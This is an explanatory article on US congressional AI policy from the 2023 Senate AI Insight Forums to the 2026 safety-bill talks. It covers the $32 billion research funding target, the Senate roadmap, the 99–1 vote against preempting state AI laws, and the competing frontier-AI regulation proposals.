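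Schumer defended the forums by saying that the Senate needed experts on a highly technical subject, and he compared the process to the one behind the CHIPS and Science Act. In *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, he also pointed to the critics he had invited from labour and civil rights groups, and promised that committees would lead once senators had listened and learned. After the forum, he praised the guests for talking to each other "unvarnished".

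Schumer invited the companies for their expertise, but that does not explain why he kept reporters out, since Smith had given expert testimony in public only the day before. A better explanation is that chief executives may admit more in private. The closed meetings left the public with no transcript to check Schumer's summaries against. His office posted his own remarks and guests' written statements, including those in *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, but reporters had to piece together the discussions from what guests told them.

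The guest lists became more varied. Of the 108 guests at the first six forums, Miller counted 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor who attended the fourth, had been unhappy with the balance of the first forum but was pleased with the later lists. Not every guest got much time to speak, though. Sixteen guests shared two hours at the fourth forum, and several people told Miller that the head of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, got a notable amount of that time. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, wanted to return to discrimination in lending but never got the chance.

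### The nine subjects

Fortune (2023) put the total at 165 guests, which matches Miller's lists if the two people who came twice count twice.

| Forum | Date (2023) | Subject | Guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | General introduction | 22 |
| 2 | 24 October | Innovation | 21 |
| 3 | 1 November | Workforce | 15 |
| 4 | 1 November | High-impact uses, such as finance and health | 16 |
| 5 | 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 |
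| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 7 | 29 November | Transparency, explainability and copyright | 19 |
| 8 | 6 December | Long-term risk and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 |
| 9 | 6 December | National security | 21 |

The forums on narrower subjects produced more definite disagreements. At the workforce forum, leaders of five unions faced employers and technology companies. Bonnie Castillo of National Nurses United wanted the law to require hospitals to show that their AI was safe and fair before using it, and to give nurses a right to bargain over it. At the elections forum, Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law described 85,000 robocalls that two activists had made in 2020 to discourage people, largely Black Americans, from voting by mail. He feared that next time callers could clone the voice of someone their targets trusted. Jennifer Huddleston of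 the libertarian Cato Institute replied that existing law still applied to anyone who used AI to intimidate voters.

Guests at the sixth forum mostly agreed that regulating AI required privacy rules, and Chris Lewis of the advocacy group Public Knowledge hoped the House would revive the privacy bill that Cantwell had declined to take up. The guests found liability harder. One company may supply the training data, another build the model and a third sell the application. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology said most people in the room would hold responsible the company best placed to prevent the harm. A court would still have to decide which company that was.

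The seventh forum covered the copyright complaint that Marsha Blackburn had raised with Altman in May. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, said AI companies had copied most news websites to train their models. The actors' union wanted a federal right for people to control their own voice and likeness, and endorsed a draft Senate bill, the NO FAKES Act. Film studios withheld their support because they thought the draft did too little to protect free speech.

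### Where the $32 billion came from

At the first forum, one guest proposed spending $32 billion on AI. Schumer did not name the guest, but Chowdhury told Roll Call it was Schmidt. Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which reported to Congress in 2021.

Schumer cited the figure again at the second forum. In *Majority Leader Schumer Closing Remarks At The Senate's Second AI Insight Forum*, he put it at at least $32 billion a year in non-defence funding and credited Schmidt's commission. Rounds gave reporters a schedule: $8 billion the next year, $16 billion the year after and $32 billion in the third. Time traced his figures to the commission as well. They total $56 billion over three years and reach Schumer's annual rate in the third, so the two senators were describing the same plan.

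At that forum, Schumer asked for another show of hands, on whether AI innovation needed significant federal funding, and again everyone agreed. The next day he told the Senate that just about everybody in the room thought $32 billion was "a floor, not a ceiling". The guests included venture capitalists, university researchers and heads of AI companies. Many of them could expect to benefit from the money, so their agreement was weak evidence that the amount was right. The figure came from a single report. The Hill reported that the working group nevertheless adopted it in the Senate AI roadmap of May 2024, with 2026 as the target year.

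China was Schumer's main reason for urgency. He told the Senate that if China took the lead in AI it would become the largest economy and spread authoritarian values, and that Republican colleagues were especially worried about national security. In April he had cited China's new rules as a reason for the United States to write its own. By October he was citing China's investment as a reason to spend, an argument that could unite senators who disagreed about regulation. He still wanted guardrails, though nobody had put a figure or a schedule on them, and he called balancing them with innovation a tough challenge.

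### Long-term risk and national security on one day

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Time that he had tried to raise the race towards superintelligence at the second forum and that another guest shut him down. The subject had its own session on the morning of 6 December. Schumer began by giving each of the 17 guests 30 seconds to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", informal terms for the probabilities that AI leads to catastrophe or to a good future.

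Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit focused on extreme risks from AI, put the probability in double digits. He said the exact number mattered little, because the odds of a coin flip and of Russian roulette would both be unacceptable. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, rejected the question and said that people were deciding the outcome, not forecasting the weather. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank generally wary of regulation, grouped the risk with other hypothetical, unproven ones, such as physicists creating a black hole in a particle accelerator.

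Russell noticed that the guests who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest. This is one participant's recollection, and a financial interest does not make a person wrong. His stronger point was that many guests said there was no risk, but none said they knew how to keep such a system under control. Okezue Bell, president of the youth technology group Fidutam, thought the sharpest disagreement was over whether artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people across most tasks) should be the main worry. Some guests argued that dealing with discrimination and disinformation now would also reduce the long-term danger.

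Besides the hosts, only two senators, Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla, came to any part of that session. Five came to the afternoon forum on national security. Its guests included the heads of Palantir, Anduril, Shield AI and Scale AI, which all sold technology to the military. Miller judged it perhaps the least balanced of the nine forums. Schumer mentioned China or its government eight times in about 450 words of opening remarks, then put his first questions to Schmidt, who called for more government funding.

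Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon policy chief, said the guests took responsible use as their starting point and discussed how to expand military AI quickly. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union replied that enforceable safeguards for civil liberties had "barely taken shape" in national security agencies. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, listed exemptions for defence and intelligence work in both the Advancing American AI Act and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. A licensing law with similar exemptions would not have covered some of the government's most consequential uses of AI.

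Matthew Biggs, president of a union of engineers and technical workers, objected to industry calls for "big bets" on AI and asked for strict oversight of the billions involved. Yet *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks* (Schumer, 2023) listed "robust investments to grow the defense AI industry" among the day's points of consensus. Without Miller's interviews, the public would have had little sign that anyone in the room had reservations.

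Rounds told reporters after the last forum that it was time for the committees "to actually step in". In late November Schumer still expected legislation within months, but by the time of Fortune's year-end review he was calling a comprehensive bipartisan bill "exceedingly ambitious". Congress had not enacted a licensing law by Blumenthal's end-of-year target.

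## 2024 and after: the Senate roadmap and what Congress has passed

Chatterjee's only confirmed credit on Politico's 2024 coverage of Congress is as a contributor to the 6 February issue of Morning Tech, which Culhane wrote. Other Politico journalists covered the Senate AI roadmap and the year-end talks. Chatterjee may have written about them too, since many Politico stories require a subscription or circulate without bylines, but no such story under her name has turned up.

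### Computing power and audits in February 2024

The main AI item in that issue covered access to computing. Few university researchers can afford the chips needed to train a large model. The National Science Foundation had launched a two-year pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, which gives researchers shared computing, datasets and models. President Biden had ordered the pilot, but only Congress could pay for a permanent service, and a White House task force had put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years.

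The CREATE AI Act was meant to provide for that. Culhane pointed out that it would redirect money already authorised for AI in the 2021 defence act, which might win over Republicans who disliked new spending. But the service would still depend on the annual spending bills, and in February Congress had not yet agreed on the 12 bills for the fiscal year that began in October.

Mike Collins, a Georgia Republican who chaired one of the two House subcommittees meeting that day, acknowledged the competition with China in his prepared remarks and said Congress had to keep America in the lead. But he complained specifically that the cost of computing had "widened the gap" between the largest technology companies and academic researchers and entrepreneurs. A programme designed to beat China might concentrate its money on the strongest laboratories, while one designed to close that gap would distribute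 it more widely. Louay Chamra, a dean at Oakland University, wanted wider distribution because his university's research classification shut it out of some federal programmes.

Hickenlooper's framework called for AI auditing standards, a national privacy law and workforce training. Without a common auditing standard, a company can choose an auditor whose test it will pass. The same day, BSA, a trade group for business software companies, asked Congress to require impact assessments for high-risk uses of AI. A company can usually carry out an impact assessment itself, so BSA was asking for a lighter requirement than an outside audit.

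### The roadmap of May 2024

By January 2024, the Senate AI working group was no longer aiming for one comprehensive law. Todd Young said that month that it was "fair to say" the Senate would produce several bills, The Washington Times (2024) reported. The roadmap the group published on 15 May ran to 31 pages (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*) and contained no legislative text.

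The roadmap's firmest number was the $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research that Schumer had taken up at the forums. Indiana University's *Federal Update* (2024) lists the Energy Department, the National Institutes of Health and NASA among the agencies that would share it. The roadmap also endorsed the CREATE AI Act, whose research service would have used little more than 1 per cent of that annual sum. Some news reports wrongly described the target as $32 billion over three years. A blog commentary, *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, suggests that the senators probably turned the gradual increase first proposed into a request for the full amount as emergency funding.

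Congress had a poor record of funding such plans. In the CHIPS and Science Act, it had promised the National Science Foundation an extra $81 billion over five years. In an episode of Politico's technology podcast that spring, the foundation's director was still trying to persuade lawmakers to provide the money.

The roadmap settled little about AI risk, despite its many requests. It called for privacy legislation, transparency requirements and protection against discriminatory uses of AI, according to the law firm Mintz's *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda Calling for $32 Billion* (2024). The 2023 hearings had divided over whether developers should have to test models before release, and the senators asked committees to work out when such a requirement would be justified. Schumer had proposed compulsory testing in April 2023. Explainability, which he had once wanted to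 require of companies, now also appeared in a list of research topics for the government to fund.

The committees therefore had to do most of the legislative work. Schumer convened their chairs and urged them to send bills to the floor on access to AI, bias, deepfakes and workers, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*. He had called this ordinary legislative process too slow in June 2023.

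Reactions to the roadmap split much as the forums had. IBM's Arvind Krishna praised it, but *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) found that most responses were critical. Lazzaro (2024) stated the complaint in her headline, *Senate AI group punts on regulation while urging the government to spend*.

Chatterjee's colleague Steven Overly interviewed two guests with opposing views on Politico's podcast. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former White House adviser whom the Senate had consulted, said the roadmap "does feel like a disappointment". He thought it favoured the technology industry and failed to deal with risks such as bias and deception. Young had earlier said, in Politico's *One GOP senator's case against a big AI bill*, that he did not expect sweeping legislation and that the answer to worries about bias, national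 security and even "doomsday scenarios" lay outside Congress.

The main question between Young and Venkatasubramanian was whether anyone outside Congress would act without being told to. The size of a bill was a lesser obstacle, since a narrow law on biased hiring software could have met part of Venkatasubramanian's objection without becoming the large bill Young opposed. Existing discrimination law already covered biased software, but no federal statute required developers to test their models. Young's position therefore works better for the old problems Rumman Chowdhury described than for the new ones.

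### What happened to the bills

On the day the roadmap came out, the Senate Rules Committee approved three bills on AI in elections, the first major AI bills to clear a committee that year, according to Axios' *Election-related AI bills advance out of Senate Rules* (2024). One would have banned deceptive AI content meant to influence federal elections, another would have required disclaimers on political advertising, and the third would have helped election officials prepare for AI.

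The Senate Commerce Committee approved ten more AI bills just before the August recess. They included the CREATE AI Act and the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the AI Safety Institute, a federal body for testing models and writing guidelines, a basis in law. The institute's standards would have been voluntary. Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) judged that the bills had come too late to pass separately and that Schumer probably hoped to attach them to must-pass legislation.

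House Republicans had less interest in a deal. Their majority leader, Steve Scalise, told Punchbowl News in June that the party opposed "heavy regulations" and spending billions of dollars on work the private sector was already doing. Steidler recalled the remark in October in *Lame Duck AI Legislation Gets Some Life*, written for the Lexington Institute, a think tank that favours limited government and strong defence. A bipartisan House task force, led by the California Republican Jay Obernolte with Ted Lieu as co-chair, was still writing its report. Obernolte said on a Politico podcast in September that the result would not be "one, 3,000-page AI bill" like the European Union's, according to Laptop Mag's *In 2024, Uncle Sam's AI task force deliberated while worries proliferated*.

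On 18 October Politico reported that congressional leaders were privately negotiating an AI package for the weeks after the election. The circulating copy of the story, *Congressional leaders negotiating potential lame-duck deal to address AI concerns*, has no byline. The story relied on two unnamed people close to the talks, one of whom said Schumer had started them. Research and workplace bills looked easiest to include, and bills on elections and misinformation hardest. The story also warned that a party expecting to gain power might prefer to wait.

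Republicans won the White House and both chambers, and by 12 November Axios (2024) called the hopes for AI regulation "all but dead", because Republicans could write their own bills in January. NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* reported that supporters, backed by the technology industry, made a last attempt to put the AI Safety Institute into law. By early December Engine, which lobbies for start-ups and wanted some of the measures passed, expected the year-end bills to leave AI out (*Startup News Digest 12/06/24*, 2024). The House task force published its report on 17 December, less than three weeks before the Congress ended.

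Members of the 118th Congress had written more than 120 AI bills, according to *Congress makes incremental progress on AI policy* from NACo, which represents county governments. None of the main proposals had become law as a separate act.

| Proposal | Furthest point by January 2025 |
|---|---|
| National AI commission (Lieu, Buck, Eshoo) | Introduced |
| AI task force (Bennet) | Introduced |
| SAFE Innovation Framework | Never a bill |
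| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Never a bill in that Congress |
| CREATE AI Act | Approved in committee |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Approved in committee |
| Three election bills | Approved in committee |
| Deepfake pornography ban (TAKE IT DOWN Act) | Passed the Senate |

Lieu's nuclear-launch bill partly succeeded. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the human decisions required to use nuclear weapons, but it did not include the spending ban Lieu wanted.

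The deepfake ban, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, came closest. *Congress May Finally Take on AI in 2025* (Chow, 2024) says it "nearly passed in 2024", and President Trump signed it in May 2025. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar sponsored the act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image after a valid complaint. It punishes one widely condemned use of AI and doesn't regulate developers' testing, so senators who disagreed about licensing had no reason to fight over it.

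### The 99–1 vote on state laws

While Congress debated, states began to write their own rules. Colorado and Connecticut both tried to regulate AI in the spring of 2024 despite heavy industry lobbying, and Colorado succeeded. This gave companies a stronger reason to want a federal law, or at least a federal ban on state AI laws.

In 2025 Cruz tried to pass the ban through the Republicans' budget bill, with a provision that would have withheld federal money from states that regulated AI. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) reported that several safety bills followed.

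Senators agreed less than the tally suggests. Cruz voted to remove his own provision once he knew it would fail. The decisive split was among Republicans, and Semafor concluded that their internal opposition had doomed the effort. Marsha Blackburn, who had pressed Altman about artists in 2023, led the move to strike the ban, partly to protect a Tennessee law on the cloning of musicians' voices. Democrats who wanted strong federal rules could vote with Republicans who wanted the federal government to leave their states alone, without either group endorsing the other's idea of what an AI law should contain.

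Everett (2025) reported in *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* that supporters of preemption tried again that December, when House Republican leaders wanted to put the ban into the annual defence bill. Congress passed the bill without it. In 2026 the White House offered its own framework, which would have overruled most state AI regulation while protecting children and creators. Democrats objected that it left out workers, privacy and any serious role for states, according to an article reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. They also had to decide whether to negotiate immediately or wait for the leverage they would gain by winning the House.

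### The 2026 talks on a safety bill

Cyberattacks changed the discussion in the late summer of 2026. LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that members of both parties worried developers could lose control of their most advanced models. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that by 10 September Cruz and Klobuchar hoped to introduce a bill as early as the following week.

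The draft centred on a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was meeting it, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could also block the release of an unsafe model, and the law would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Cruz had opposed new regulators in 2023, so a federal power to stop a product was a large concession, but he could show Republicans the override of state laws in return.

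The talks stalled within three weeks. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement on the text and that any markup would have to wait until after the election. "I'm frustrated by that," he told Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Meanwhile, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

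### Party lines and China

Chatterjee and Bordelon's headline of September 2023 described a Senate starting to "fracture" over AI. Three years later, the divisions still did not follow party lines neatly. Democrats generally wanted heavier regulation, but *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026), published in the conservative Washington Examiner, described lawmakers as "all over the map" even within their own parties. Hawley, a Republican, had spent three years asking for stricter federal control than many Democrats did. Party affected the timing of legislation more than lawmakers' positions on it. Republicans had a reason to wait after the 2024 election, and Democrats had the same reason before the 2026 one, so a bill with support in both parties could die without anyone voting against it.

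China became the leading argument in some AI debates, including the one over chips, and faded in others. In early December 2026, committees in both chambers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed, and members of both parties attacked him. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, expected more hearings and subpoenas. Nvidia's William Dally had told senators in 2023 that restricting sales would only send customers elsewhere, but by late 2026 that argument had little support in Congress.

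Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control came first in the debate over model safety. A letter on AI that the Office of Sen. John Hickenlooper (2026) released on 19 November does not mention China. This is a striking change from October 2023, when Schumer cited Chinese competition to the Senate as his main reason for urgency, but one senator's letter cannot show that his colleagues have stopped caring about competing with China.

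### The Senate after the 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. On 1 December their senators chose Schumer over Chris Van Hollen of Maryland as majority leader for the Congress that begins in January 2027, according to MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). Schumer, who ran the AI Insight Forums, will again control the Senate's agenda, this time with a House Speaker from his own party, Hakeem Jeffries of New York.

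AI was an issue in the leadership race. Hickenlooper's letter asked both candidates for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation". He had proposed auditing standards in February 2024, and now he wanted a strong system of third-party evaluation. He also suggested that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human control.

Hickenlooper also proposed a Senate select committee on AI. Giella (2026) reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* that Van Hollen preferred a joint committee with the House, along with mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the harm their products cause. Either committee could give AI a permanent home in Congress, but much depends on its powers. Hickenlooper said his would "complement" existing committees. If it could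 not send bills to the floor, it would share the main weakness of the forums, and the chairs of the existing committees would keep control of legislation.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee and in line to lead it again, may be the most important of those chairs. In October she published principles for AI law that included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). She has also joined Hickenlooper, Young and Blackburn in reintroducing the Future of AI Innovation Act (Office of Sen. John Hickenlooper, *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Senators Reintroduce Bill to Accelerate AI Innovation, Strengthen U.S. Leadership*, 2026).

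Stricter proposals than hers have already been published. Hashim and colleagues, whose newsletter openly welcomes tougher regulation, compared three that were released or revised around the start of December. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones.

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release, a full licensing system of the kind Blumenthal and Hawley outlined in 2023.
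- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would rely on independent evaluators too, but without binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal use. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities.

Don Beyer, one of the SAFE draft's three sponsors, suggested in 2023 that Congress begin with smaller pieces. The draft is the only bipartisan one of the three proposals, because another sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, is a Republican. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, a long delay for a bill meant to control the pace of AI development. The White House's SI Force is moving sooner and has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

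None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so they leave out the main thing Cruz wanted from the September talks. That omission could matter more than the details of testing. Hickenlooper estimated that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Even if all 56 voted in favour, Schumer would need at least four Republicans to end debate, and a bill that passed both chambers would then go to Trump.
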